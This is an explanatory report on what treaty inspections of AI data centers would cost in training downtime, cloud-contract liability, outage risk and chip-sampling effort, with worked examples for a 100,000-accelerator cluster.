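Renting an NVIDIA B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour on November 28, 2026, and renting a B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These prices are probably a high estimate of the loss from a pause. For a firm that owns its chips, the price measures the rent they could have earned, which changes quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply and falling prices.

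GPU rental prices may not reflect the value of the work lost during a pause. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that in 2026 they moved in the opposite direction from the price of AI tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for.

### A 96-hour visit, worked three ways

Suppose inspectors spend 96 hours at a data center during a 90-day run, the same limit that the chemical treaty sets for a Schedule 2 plant. The totals below are an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. They rest on these assumptions:

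- The run would take 90 days (2,160 hours) without the visit, including time lost to ordinary failures.
- It uses 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, in one synchronous job.
- Saving takes 5 minutes, which is a cautious guess, and restarting takes 10 minutes, Meta's figure for about 98,000 GPUs.
- The operator has enough notice to save first, so the machines repeat no work.
- Servers that inspectors have opened or switched off need a 2.5-hour test.
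- An idle accelerator costs $9.52 an hour.

In an inspection that leaves the run going, inspectors read records, interview staff and look at running machines from the outside. This takes only staff time and doesn't delay the run unless there is an accident. If somebody pulled out the wrong cable and crashed the job, the operator would lose 10 minutes restarting it and, at Meta's checkpoint interval, about 17 minutes repeating work. The total loss would be about 44,000 accelerator-hours, or $420,000.

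**Inspectors examine racks in rotation.** They choose 1% of the racks, holding 1,000 accelerators, and examine a quarter of them each day. The operator has 250 spare accelerators beyond the 100,000 in the run. Each morning it pauses the run for 15 minutes and swaps the spares for the racks due for inspection that day. After inspection and testing, those racks serve as the next day's spares. The four pauses total one hour, or 100,000 accelerator-hours. Keeping 250 accelerators out of the run for four days adds 24,000, for a total worth about $1.2 million.

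If inspectors freeze the whole cluster for the full 96 hours, the training run is delayed by 98 hours and 45 minutes, including the time to save, restart and test every machine. The cluster loses 9.9 million accelerator-hours, worth $94 million.

| | Delay to the run | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost | Share of the run's accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops | None | 0 | $0 | 0% |
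| Racks take turns | 1 hour | 124,000 | $1.2 million | 0.06% |
| Everything stops | 98.75 hours | 9.9 million | $94 million | 4.6% |

The 96-hour inspection alone takes up 4 of the 90 days, or 4.4%. Saving, restarting and testing account for the rest of the lost time. Stopping everything loses about 80 times as much training time as inspecting the racks in turn, although the inspectors are on site for four days either way.

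A one-hour delay in a 90-day run would be hard to notice. Midday heat slowed the GPUs training Llama 3, so its training speed varied by 1% to 2% over each day. A four-day delay is more serious. If ByteDance's three-month run had an effective training time of 97%, it lost roughly 2.7 days to all its failures and restarts combined. Monthly visits that each caused a four-day delay would add about 12 days to a 90-day run, compared with three hours if racks took turns. How much those 12 days mattered to the firm would depend partly on whether its rivals faced the same inspections.

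Inspecting racks in turn causes little disruption only if the cluster has enough spare servers. ByteDance keeps four standby machines for a job of 1,024. At that ratio, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 49 spares, and inspections would tie up about 31 of them every day. The remaining 18 might not cover ordinary failures, so the operator would probably want a few more. Smaller projects can keep a higher proportion of spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open language model with four spare servers for 60 working ones.

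Without spares, the loss depends on how the operator divides the job. In ordinary synchronous training, the run would stop until the racks came back or the operator rearranged it to use fewer machines. Meta's replica design would let the run continue at reduced speed. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Losing one replica for 96 hours would waste about 786,000 accelerator-hours, or $7.5 million. If inspectors took racks from all 12 replicas at once, the entire run would stop, so they could still choose racks at random but should examine them one replica at a time.

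Taking racks offline in turn works only if the building lets technicians cut power to one rack while its neighbors keep running. The operators at O'Neil's roundtable warned that a site that can't do maintenance while running could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity during a required shutdown. An inspection that involved the power or cooling system could cause similar disruption at such a site.

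Even stopping a training run completely might not halt all of a firm's research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that AI companies also use computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A firm with several sites could continue some of this work elsewhere. It could also let inspectors start with machines running small experiments, which are easier to pause. A firm training on its own cluster also owes no customer a refund for the pause, unlike a cloud provider with an uptime commitment.

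### Reinforcement learning can spare more machines

The worked example is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text or other data. Removing 1% of the accelerators during pretraining without replacing them can stop the other 99%. Reinforcement learning is less easily disrupted, because much of it consists of separate attempts at tasks.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 programming problems. Each of these 16,000 attempts needs a copy of the model, but none depends on the others. If inspectors remove 1% of the machines generating attempts, the round can continue on the remaining machines, which have 160 more attempts to make and take about 1% longer to finish.

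The machines that generate and score attempts are also easy to restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as stateless, meaning they hold nothing the system can't copy from elsewhere. In its design for 512 GPUs, a generating machine that fails loads the model's current parameters and resumes work in under a minute. That is a design figure rather than a measurement, but Reflection's much larger system also kept running when serving machines failed.

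Long tasks reduce the advantage. If an AI agent has been working on a problem for three hours when its machine leaves the cluster, the system may have to restart the attempt. Interruptions are also more likely to hit long attempts, so a system that discarded interrupted attempts instead of repeating them would train on too many short tasks.

The easiest machines to release hold no lasting record of the run, so inspectors may learn little from them about what the operator has been training. The machines that update the model would be more informative because they hold its accumulated progress, but removing them would stop the job.

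Meta's replicas bring some of this flexibility to pretraining. To test whether repeatedly removing and restoring replicas harms a model, Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at once, for as long as 4,000 steps. At Meta's usual pace on a large cluster, 4,000 steps would take 22 hours, nearly as long as a day's inspection. Training fluctuated more, but the final models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. The experiment doesn't prove that a model with trillions of parameters would recover equally well, but AI companies rarely test such questions at full size because almost none can afford to repeat a run that large.

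### Could a restart introduce new faults?

An operator who accepts all these figures could still object to restarting the run. A run that was going well might develop a fault when it restarts that takes days to find, and the formula for lost time doesn't include this risk.

Restarts sometimes cause trouble. Wan and colleagues warn that a restarted job may receive machines that are already in poor condition. In one case at ByteDance, a diagnostic tool undid a setting that held the GPUs at a constant speed, and training slowed. An inspector's software could make the same kind of mistake. New hardware is also risky. The Salamandra team trained on a new cluster, which made faulty GPUs more likely and required occasional maintenance and performance tests. A standby server that has never carried a full training load might have hidden defects too. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training,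 explains that heavy loads can bring out defects that factory tests miss.

The hardest faults to find are silent ones, in which a chip produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM*. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent errors and invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but finding the cause took several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for such an error. The NVIDIA diagnostic tool it uses detects only about 70% of these faults.

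Still, restarts rarely lead to long investigations. Only 3 of Llama 3's 466 interruptions required significant intervention by staff. Even if each of those 3 had taken a full day to resolve, the average would be about 9 minutes per restart. That would add 37 minutes to the hour lost when racks take turns, which is probably an overestimate because restarting may not have caused the problems. ByteDance's engineers evidently consider the risk acceptable, since they restart runs just to install better code.

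These records come from restarts that keep nearly all the same machines. ByteDance tests its standby machines in advance and replaces as few machines as it can. Swapping in 31 tested servers would be a larger version of what operators already do every day. There is much less evidence about shutting down 100,000 accelerators for four days and restarting them. Electricity is one concern. When Llama 3's GPUs all started or stopped together, the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, which strained the grid. Meta has since added a system that smooths such changes, and in the 98,000-GPU test it added 45 seconds to the delay after a failure. After a long stop, an operator would probably restart the whole cluster in stages, which could take longer than the 10 minutes assumed above.

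Operators and inspectors could also disagree about who caused a fault. Wan and colleagues note that when a run fails soon after a code update, engineers struggle to tell whether the new code or the hardware is responsible. After an inspection, the inspectors would be a third possible cause. ByteDance has a test that could help, in which each machine trains a small model for one step on the same data and the results must match exactly. If a server passed before the inspection and failed afterwards, the operator would have some evidence for a complaint, although an intermittent fault could escape both tests. The operator should also avoid installing new training code during the same stop, since that would add another possible cause.

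## Uptime promises in cloud contracts

Many firms train their models on rented machines. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out GPUs, values its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI is using that computing power to train its next models. If inspectors stopped a cluster that OpenAI was renting, CoreWeave might break a promise to OpenAI, and the contract's wording would decide which company bore the loss.

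Cloud providers usually promise that a service will be available for a stated share of each month. They set out this uptime commitment, and the compensation for breaking it, in a service-level agreement.

### What the percentages allow

A percentage converts into time like this:

allowed downtime = (100% − promised uptime) × length of the month

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, or 720 hours.

| Promised uptime | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
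|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 95% | 36 hours |

An inspection that stopped everything for 96 hours would leave the service running for 624 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, or 86.7%, which would break every promise in the table. A single 15-minute pause would break a promise of 99.99% if it counted as downtime, but often it would not count.

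### What counts as downtime

In its *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises 99.5% uptime for each computer it rents out, which it calls an instance. For customers who spread their instances across at least two separate locations in a region, it promises 99.99% uptime for the region.

An instance is unavailable when it has no connection to the outside world. Under the 99.99% promise, downtime counts only when all of the customer's instances in two or more locations lose their connections at the same time.

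These definitions measure connectivity rather than useful work. If a customer pauses a training run for 15 minutes while technicians swap some servers, the other servers stay connected and AWS counts no downtime for them, even though the whole job is idle. Inspectors could also close one location for four days without affecting the 99.99% promise, as long as the customer's instances elsewhere stayed connected. The customer could still claim for each instance at the closed location under the 99.5% promise.

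The main compensation is a credit against future bills. It starts at 10% of the month's bill, rises to 30% when uptime falls below 99%, and reaches 100% when uptime falls below 95%. If inspectors examined a server for 24 hours and the operator then tested it for 2.5 hours, its uptime for the month would be 96.3%, and the customer could claim a credit for 30% of that server's bill. If the server were off for 96 hours, the customer could pay nothing for the month, saving 7.5 times the price of the missing hours. Customers have to apply for the credit and send logs as evidence. AWS also automatically waives the charge for any hour in which a single instance is unavailable for more than six minutes. The agreement offers no other compensation. Credits this large would give AWS a strong reason to argue that an inspection fell under one of the agreement's exclusions.

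CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which apply to customers who don't negotiate their own, also count a lost connection to a disk as downtime, but not interruptions shorter than a minute. CoreWeave promises 99.9% uptime to customers who use several regions and 99% to those who use one. Its credits can't exceed half the month's bill.

### Contracts for a whole cluster

The largest customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave has published two such contracts in securities filings, with some passages blacked out. The filings leave out the exhibits that set the uptime percentages, but they show when CoreWeave may interrupt the service and who pays.

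CoreWeave's May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI lets CoreWeave suspend the service if OpenAI fails to pay its bills or asks for a suspension. Otherwise, CoreWeave may suspend it only because of a court or law enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator, an outage that both companies have agreed on, or force majeure (events outside a party's control). OpenAI doesn't pay for the service it misses unless its own breach of the contract was the sole cause of the order. A 96-hour suspension in a 30-day month would therefore cost CoreWeave about 13% of that month's fees.

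If force majeure interrupts the service for 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover what it has prepaid. A four-day visit would be far shorter than that, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could keep a cluster switched off for a year.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, favors CoreWeave more. Meta cannot claim damages for interruptions caused by maintenance or force majeure, and it must keep paying during force majeure until the event has lasted a redacted length of time. An inspection that could cost CoreWeave its fees under the other contract could therefore leave Meta paying for idle machines under this one.

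With a few exceptions, both contracts bar the customer from claiming its larger losses, such as revenue lost because a model came out late.

### Which exclusions would cover an inspection

None of these documents mentions treaty inspections, so a provider would have to rely on clauses meant for other events.

| Contract | Planned maintenance | Government orders and outside events |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | No exclusion listed | No credit if the cause is beyond AWS's reasonable control |
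| CoreWeave, standard terms | No credit if CoreWeave announced it in advance | No credit if the cause is beyond CoreWeave's reasonable control |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Allowed with five business days' notice, or 24 hours for critical work | Regulators' binding demands permit suspension; force majeure includes government actions |
| CoreWeave and Meta | One 48-hour window a quarter if needed, plus shorter ones | Government orders permit suspension; force majeure includes acts of government |

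The maintenance clauses are a poor fit because an inspection doesn't maintain anything. At AWS, they would give no protection even if both sides agreed to call the visit maintenance, because the *Amazon EC2 Service Level Agreement* excluded maintenance in 2017 but no longer does. Under Meta's contract, a 96-hour stop would use up two quarters of long maintenance windows. Inspectors could still time a visit to coincide with real maintenance, as they do at reactors.

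The clauses on government orders fit inspections much better. Under OpenAI's contract, the order must come from "a regulatory agency that has oversight authority over CoreWeave". An international inspectorate would not have that authority on its own, but a national agency could issue the order on its behalf if national law allowed it. The clause also limits the suspension to what the order makes necessary, so an order to open ten servers would not excuse CoreWeave for shutting down the whole cluster.

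Force majeure clauses are less certain to cover an inspection. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave ends its list of qualifying events with "any other similar unforeseeable event", and it excuses CoreWeave only if there was no reasonable way around the problem. An inspection treaty would probably be public long before the first visit, so OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave foresaw the interruption and should have kept spare servers ready. Meta's contract has no such wording about foreseeability. At AWS, a government-ordered surprise visit would plausibly be beyond the company's control, but a visit on a date AWS had chosen might not be.

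Some parts of an inspection would probably need new wording or a new law:

- **Surprise visits.** CoreWeave has to tell OpenAI about a cause for suspension as soon as it knows of one, unless the law forbids it. Meta's contract also requires a warning where the law allows, so that Meta can seek protection in court first. An inspectorate that wanted to arrive before anyone could overwrite a machine's memory would need a law against such warnings.
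- **Network taps.** CoreWeave may not intercept OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or a regulator's binding demand. It also needs OpenAI's written consent for changes to the agreed technical specifications, which might include a tap that slowed the network.
- **Usage records.** CoreWeave may collect statistics about its own performance, including how much of the cluster's capacity is in use. The statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or secrets, but an inspectorate might want that level of detail.

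New contracts could treat inspections as a separate category of event, with a limit on hours per quarter and a rule about who pays. Existing contracts are harder to change because each side would want something in return, so governments might have to override some terms by law.

### Renting a cluster and buying answers

A customer who rents a cluster for training has exclusive use of a stated number of machines. If inspectors remove some and nobody replaces them, the customer has less than it is paying for, and a synchronous training run may stop altogether. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it replace hardware with identical or similar equipment, provided that the change doesn't delay or degrade the service. CoreWeave could therefore install spare servers while inspectors worked through the racks, and OpenAI would lose only the time needed to pause and restart its job.

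However, the spares have to exist. The data center managers at O'Neil's roundtable expected training systems to be too expensive for operators to keep backups of individual machines. The managers came from finance, manufacturing, healthcare and companies that rent out data center space, none of which build the largest models. Meta and ByteDance keep standby machines for training, so the managers were probably too pessimistic about big clusters.

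When a customer buys answers from a model, the provider can send each request to whichever replica is free. The uptime promise therefore has to cover the service rather than a particular server's connection. NVIDIA (2025), for example, sets separate availability levels for each of its cloud services, along with capacity levels where they apply. Capacity matters because a service can be available but too busy to answer every request.

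If a provider has 1,000 replicas and needs 800 at the busiest time of day, inspectors could remove 10 without customers noticing. If they removed 500, the provider could answer only 62.5% of requests at the peak. The managers at O'Neil's roundtable agreed that reliability becomes more important once customers are using a model.

Providers already maintain servers a few at a time. CoreWeave's *Status and incidents*, a guide for customers, describes how the company stops sending new work to a group of servers, moves the existing work off them and restarts them in batches.

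One recent job resembled installing monitoring equipment for an inspectorate. CoreWeave's *Planned Maintenance In Progress* (2026) announced that technicians would add permanent power meters and circuit monitors to 24 power distribution systems in October. They would isolate one system, install the equipment, restore the power and check it before starting on the next. They would finish all 24 within 61.5 hours, an average of at most 2.6 hours per system. CoreWeave expected no customer outage because the computers would run on their other power sources meanwhile, but it warned that a second power failure during the work could disrupt the service.

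That notice came out before the work began, so it is evidence of what an operator considers safe, not of how the job went. A power meter is also simpler than a network tap because data doesn't pass through it. The method would still suit an inspectorate that wanted to measure electricity use, but only at sites with spare power sources.

### Promised and measured uptime

Providers' uptime promises are easier to find than their actual uptime. In early October 2026, CoreWeave's status page showed five incidents and nine maintenance periods over the previous 30 days, but no overall uptime figure. Some of those incidents may have affected very few customers.

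The clusters in earlier sections give a rough comparison. Restarts took up about 0.1% of the available time on NVIDIA's 918-GPU serving cluster, equivalent to 99.9% uptime. Meta's and ByteDance's better training runs had an effective training time of 95% to 97%, a stricter measure than uptime because it also subtracts time spent repeating work. Even so, a 96-hour stop would reduce a 30-day month to 86.7%, well below that range, before counting any ordinary failures.

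A large outage can use up more than a year of allowed downtime. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a study from the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), lists an 11-hour outage in late 2025 that disrupted trading on major financial markets. Eleven hours of downtime in a 30-day month would leave 98.5% uptime. A 99.9% promise allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so an 11-hour outage would use up slightly more than 15 months' allowance.

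The study also lists an AWS failure from the same months that lasted several hours for many users. A five-hour outage would reduce uptime for the month to 99.3%, far below what AWS promises for a region. But the fault began in the system that manages network addresses for one of AWS's databases, so customers whose rented computers stayed connected might have had no claim under the compute agreement, even if their own services stopped working.

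### Could a visit cause an outage?

Inspectors could cause unplanned downtime, for instance by rushing a technician into a mistake. In a 2026 survey that Donnellan and colleagues report, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. When asked how people had caused outages, 59% blamed staff who failed to follow procedures, 36% incorrect procedures and 25% installation problems.

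The survey covers only failures, not the visits and repairs that went smoothly, so these figures can't be used to estimate the chance that a visit will cause an outage. The answers are also opinions, from about 200 managers, about what went wrong. Still, the figures support the simple precaution of agreeing on a written procedure before inspectors touch anything and then following it.

The 11-hour outage began with a mistake during maintenance of a cooling system. In South Korea, also in 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government computing facility. The fire injured people, disrupted hundreds of systems and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Inspectors counting chips would have little reason to handle cooling equipment or batteries. Asking technicians to cut the power to a rack would be riskier, since power problems caused 45% of the most recent serious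 outages in another of the institute's surveys.

Among respondents who had suffered a major network outage, 41% named faulty configuration or badly managed changes as a common cause, more than named any other. Installing a network tap changes the network, so it would probably be riskier than a tour of the building, even if the tap itself never failed.

AI training sites could be more fragile than the survey figures suggest. Donnellan and colleagues write that some large sites were built quickly with relatively little protection against failures, although newer ones seem to have more. Nobody yet understands well how often these sites fail or why.

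### The November 2026 outages

A series of failures in November 2026 drew attention to the danger of changing systems while people depend on them. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations each organization gave.

| Organization | Date | Stated cause | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
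| Microsoft | November 11 | A failed server upgrade, which the company traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | What the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | A network malfunction | Why the network malfunctioned |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | Where the bug came from |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update | What was wrong with the update |
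| National Security Agency | November 17 | Systems that did not restart properly after security patching | Which part of the patching failed |

The aviation failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had problems in the same week and gave even less detail. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

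Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the National Security Agency's outage to urgent patches for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had recently helped to find those flaws, so its part in the outage was indirect. The agency said only that an internal network had gone offline during routine maintenance.

At Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency, the outage followed a change to a working system, although none of the outages described here involved inspectors. An inspectorate that gave operators a few days to install monitoring software everywhere would require the same kind of hurried change. Operators could reduce the risk by trying the software on a few racks first and keeping a way to remove it.

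A slow rollout would not catch every defect. Microsoft began deploying its network fix in the summer, but the defect didn't cause the outage until November. If a monitoring device had a similar defect, the inspectors might have left long before the cluster failed. OpenAI's contract excuses CoreWeave only while a government order requires the suspension, so a failure months later would probably count as ordinary downtime. CoreWeave would then owe its customer whatever the contract provides, and it would need a separate agreement with the inspectorate to recover any of that money.

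## Checking chips that are soon replaced

Before inspectors can judge what a cluster is doing, they need to know that it contains the chips the operator declared. If some are missing, the operator may be using them elsewhere. The operator could also use undeclared chips for forbidden work in the same building, or tamper with a chip so that it sends inspectors false reports.

Suppose an inspector arrives with a list of serial numbers for 100,000 accelerators. They are installed in racks like NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 accelerators and weighs about two tons, according to the manufacturer ASUS. The accelerators would fill about 1,389 of these racks.

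### From counting racks to removing chips

| Check | Does the machine stop? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | No | No measured time |
| Reading serial numbers | Not for labels on the outside | Under 10 minutes of staff time per chip (estimate) |
| Querying chips electronically | Briefly, for some tests | 2.9 seconds per test (measured) |
| Opening a liquid-cooled tray | Yes | No measured time |
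| Removing a chip | Yes | Two to four days plus the return journey (proposed); no measured time for laboratory study |

Counting racks takes only staff time, and inspectors might not have to travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a video tour in which the operator's staff carry a camera wherever an auditor directs. The auditor can ask them to hold up a code or walk to a particular rack, which makes it harder to substitute an AI-generated video. The proposal is for enforcing American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the same methods to help monitor international agreements. A count shows how many chips a site could hold, but not what is inside the racks.

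Inspectors can compare serial numbers with purchase and delivery records. They can read the label on a server without shutting it down, but labels are easy to fake. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced the missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for altered stickers and confirm that the equipment works.

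A replica can't respond to an electronic query, but NVIDIA's data center chips have a built-in identity and can send a signed report of their firmware and settings, a process called attestation. Attestation requires a protected operating mode and trust in NVIDIA's system of cryptographic keys, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. If the operator doesn't normally use that mode, switching it on may require restarting the machine.

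An expert with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key and let another device answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. On 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, each test took about 2.9 seconds and identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Running the test twice and using the better match raised the accuracy to 100%.

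The test occupies the whole GPU, so training would presumably have to pause. Running it twice on all 100,000 accelerators at the same time would take about six seconds. However, 24 GPUs is a small sample, and Tee and Happel still have to establish whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a change in temperature.

Inspectors have to open a machine to look for physical tampering. Shavit (2023) argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that an owner would struggle to hide from a later inspection. In a liquid-cooled rack, a technician would first have to shut down the tray and disconnect it from the coolant. The rack's 72 accelerators exchange data over a shared network, so removing one tray could interrupt work across the rack. The inspection proposals don't include measurements of how long these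 steps take. Reflection's acceptance test for repaired machines would add 2 to 2.5 hours if operators used it after an inspection.

Removing a chip for inspection takes longest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A similar plan from 2023 would have officials check each chip's identity, look for tampering, and send it back within a day or two. A full laboratory study could take much longer or destroy the chip. Sending a single GPU is simpler than sending part of a liquid-cooled tray, where the operator may have to remove and send a board with several chips on it.

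### How many chips to check

The 2023 plan came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2023) estimated that its staff would need less than 10 minutes per chip. At 10 minutes each, checking all 100,000 would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of one person's working time. Inspectors would therefore check a random sample:

chance of finding at least one wrong chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

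If a fraction f of the chips are wrong, a randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − f of being right. The probability that all n chips inspectors check are right is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one wrong chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the chips are wrong, a sample of 300 gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of chips that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
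|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the cluster makes almost no difference to how many chips inspectors need to sample. If 1% of the chips are wrong, a sample of 300 works as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a large training run, so inspectors might want to detect a smaller fraction in a larger cluster.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every wrong chip they check. If they recognize only half, they need to sample about 600 chips. They must also choose the chips themselves and reveal their choice too late for the operator to fix those machines first.

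A sample from the declared list cannot include an undeclared chip. Baker (2023) therefore proposes, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that inspectors also pick chips in the server room and look them up on the list. Other inspectors would watch the exits in case someone moved chips to another room during the visit.

Inspectors have to spread their sample across the cluster, so they can't save much work by checking a few whole racks. Five racks hold 360 accelerators, but if the operator has put all 1,000 wrong chips in 14 racks, five randomly chosen racks will include at least one of those 14 only about 5% of the time.

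### Withdrawing 300 chips from 100,000

A random sample of 300 chips would come from almost 300 different trays and about 270 different racks. The disruption depends on how much equipment must shut down with each chip. The figures below assume four accelerators per tray and use the B200 rental price of $9.52 an hour.

| Equipment offline for each chip | Accelerators offline | Share of the cluster | Cost of one day |
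|---|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 300 | 0.3% | $69,000 |
| Its tray | 1,200 | 1.2% | $274,000 |
| Its rack | 19,400 | 19% | $4.4 million |

Without replacements, the whole training run would stop. With the 250 spare accelerators from the earlier example of a 96-hour visit, the operator could release about 62 trays a day and finish the sample in five days. If whole racks had to go offline, the spares would cover only three racks a day, and the sample would take 90 days, as long as the training run itself.

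Finishing the checks in five days would cost about $1.5 million, mostly for five 15-minute pauses to swap the trays. The operator could avoid most of this cost by swapping the trays when a failure has already stopped the run, which would happen about every 50 minutes at Meta's measured failure rate.

Inspectors could also withdraw fewer chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming them by attestation. Inspectors might query all 300 chips electronically and open only 30 trays. That would catch most replicas, but if someone had physically altered 1% of the chips in ways visible only with the tray open, inspecting one chip in each of the 30 trays would find an altered one only 26% of the time.

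### What inspection programs might cost

The most detailed estimates date from 2023, when there were far fewer AI chips. CNAS wanted to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips out of a million that American companies had exported. A 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip would require 229 checks. Repeating these every six months would mean roughly 500 checks a year, or one check for every 2,000 chips.

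CNAS estimated that the plan would cost $10.9 million a year. Salaries and overheads for 33 staff made up $9.9 million of that, so 5,000 checks would cost only $0.9 million more than 500. The same staff could supposedly handle 30,000 checks. At the plan's price of $200 per check, 30,000 checks would bring the total to $16.8 million, more than the $10 million to $12 million CNAS gave for a program of that size.

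Shavit considered the harder task of finding traces of a forbidden training run. Special firmware would make each chip record the contents of its memory at random moments, and inspectors would compare those records with the operator's account of its training. With 10 million chips in the world, catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

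Larger runs need fewer checks because more chips hold evidence of them. For an operator with 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, Shavit calculated that a run of that size would require 771 checks a year and one about 13 times larger would require 60.

Baker asked whether such a program would disrupt industry more than nuclear inspections do. He imagined a stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, which would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By comparison, he estimated that the IAEA examined about 140,000 items a year, not counting seals. If each check took 100 chips out of use for a day, as he assumed, about 0.006% of all chip time would be lost. An allowance of 100 chips would cover a whole 72-accelerator rack but not a stopped training run, since a check that idled 100,000 accelerators for a day would lose 1,000 times as much chip time as Baker assumed.

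In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought a simpler program could start immediately if countries granted access. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none left the building.

Avellar and Grunewald's more recent proposal would use electronic location checks first and reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports, because inspections take so much labor. It does not estimate how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. In an electronic check, a trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply, since a distant chip can't answer as quickly as a nearby one. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method would not detect theft during shipping, because a chip can answer only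 when it is switched on and connected.

They also argue that asking for chips back would be only a small burden because data centers already replace faulty ones. CNAS guessed that about 5% of chips would fail each year, but a later study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center found a replacement rate of about 0.45%. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would need 450 replacements a year. Checking one chip in 2,000 would add 50.

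A program that required 95% confidence about every cluster would be much more disruptive. A sample of 300 chips is as many as technicians ordinarily replace in eight months, and removing that many every quarter would nearly quadruple the number they remove in a year.

### Why an inventory goes out of date

NVIDIA has recently released a new or upgraded generation of data center chips about once a year. The Vera Rubin generation had $20 billion of sales in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was almost a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that NVIDIA reported for the quarter. An inspector who learned last year what a genuine tray looks like may have to learn again, and monitoring devices such as network taps may need to be redesigned.

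The schedule sometimes slips. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported that analysts expected NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, to be delayed to 2028 because of problems with a circuit board. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, NVIDIA's chief executive said that the company's plans were intact but did not address the reported delay. A delay would give inspectors longer to get used to the current racks, although operators would still be replacing older ones.

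Operators don't replace all their chips each time a new one comes out. Large cloud companies have typically spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. This depreciation period is an estimate, and a company may use its chips for a longer or shorter time.

If an operator with 100,000 accelerators replaced them every five years, it would replace 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day if it spread the work evenly. After 18 days, 1% of the inspector's list would be wrong even though nobody had cheated. In practice, the operator would probably replace a whole room at once, so the list might stay accurate for a year and then become badly wrong within a week.

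American export records already have this problem. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are still on site. Data centers with a special American export authorization must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. At 20,000 replacements a year, a report could list 10,000 chips that had been replaced by the time the next one arrived.

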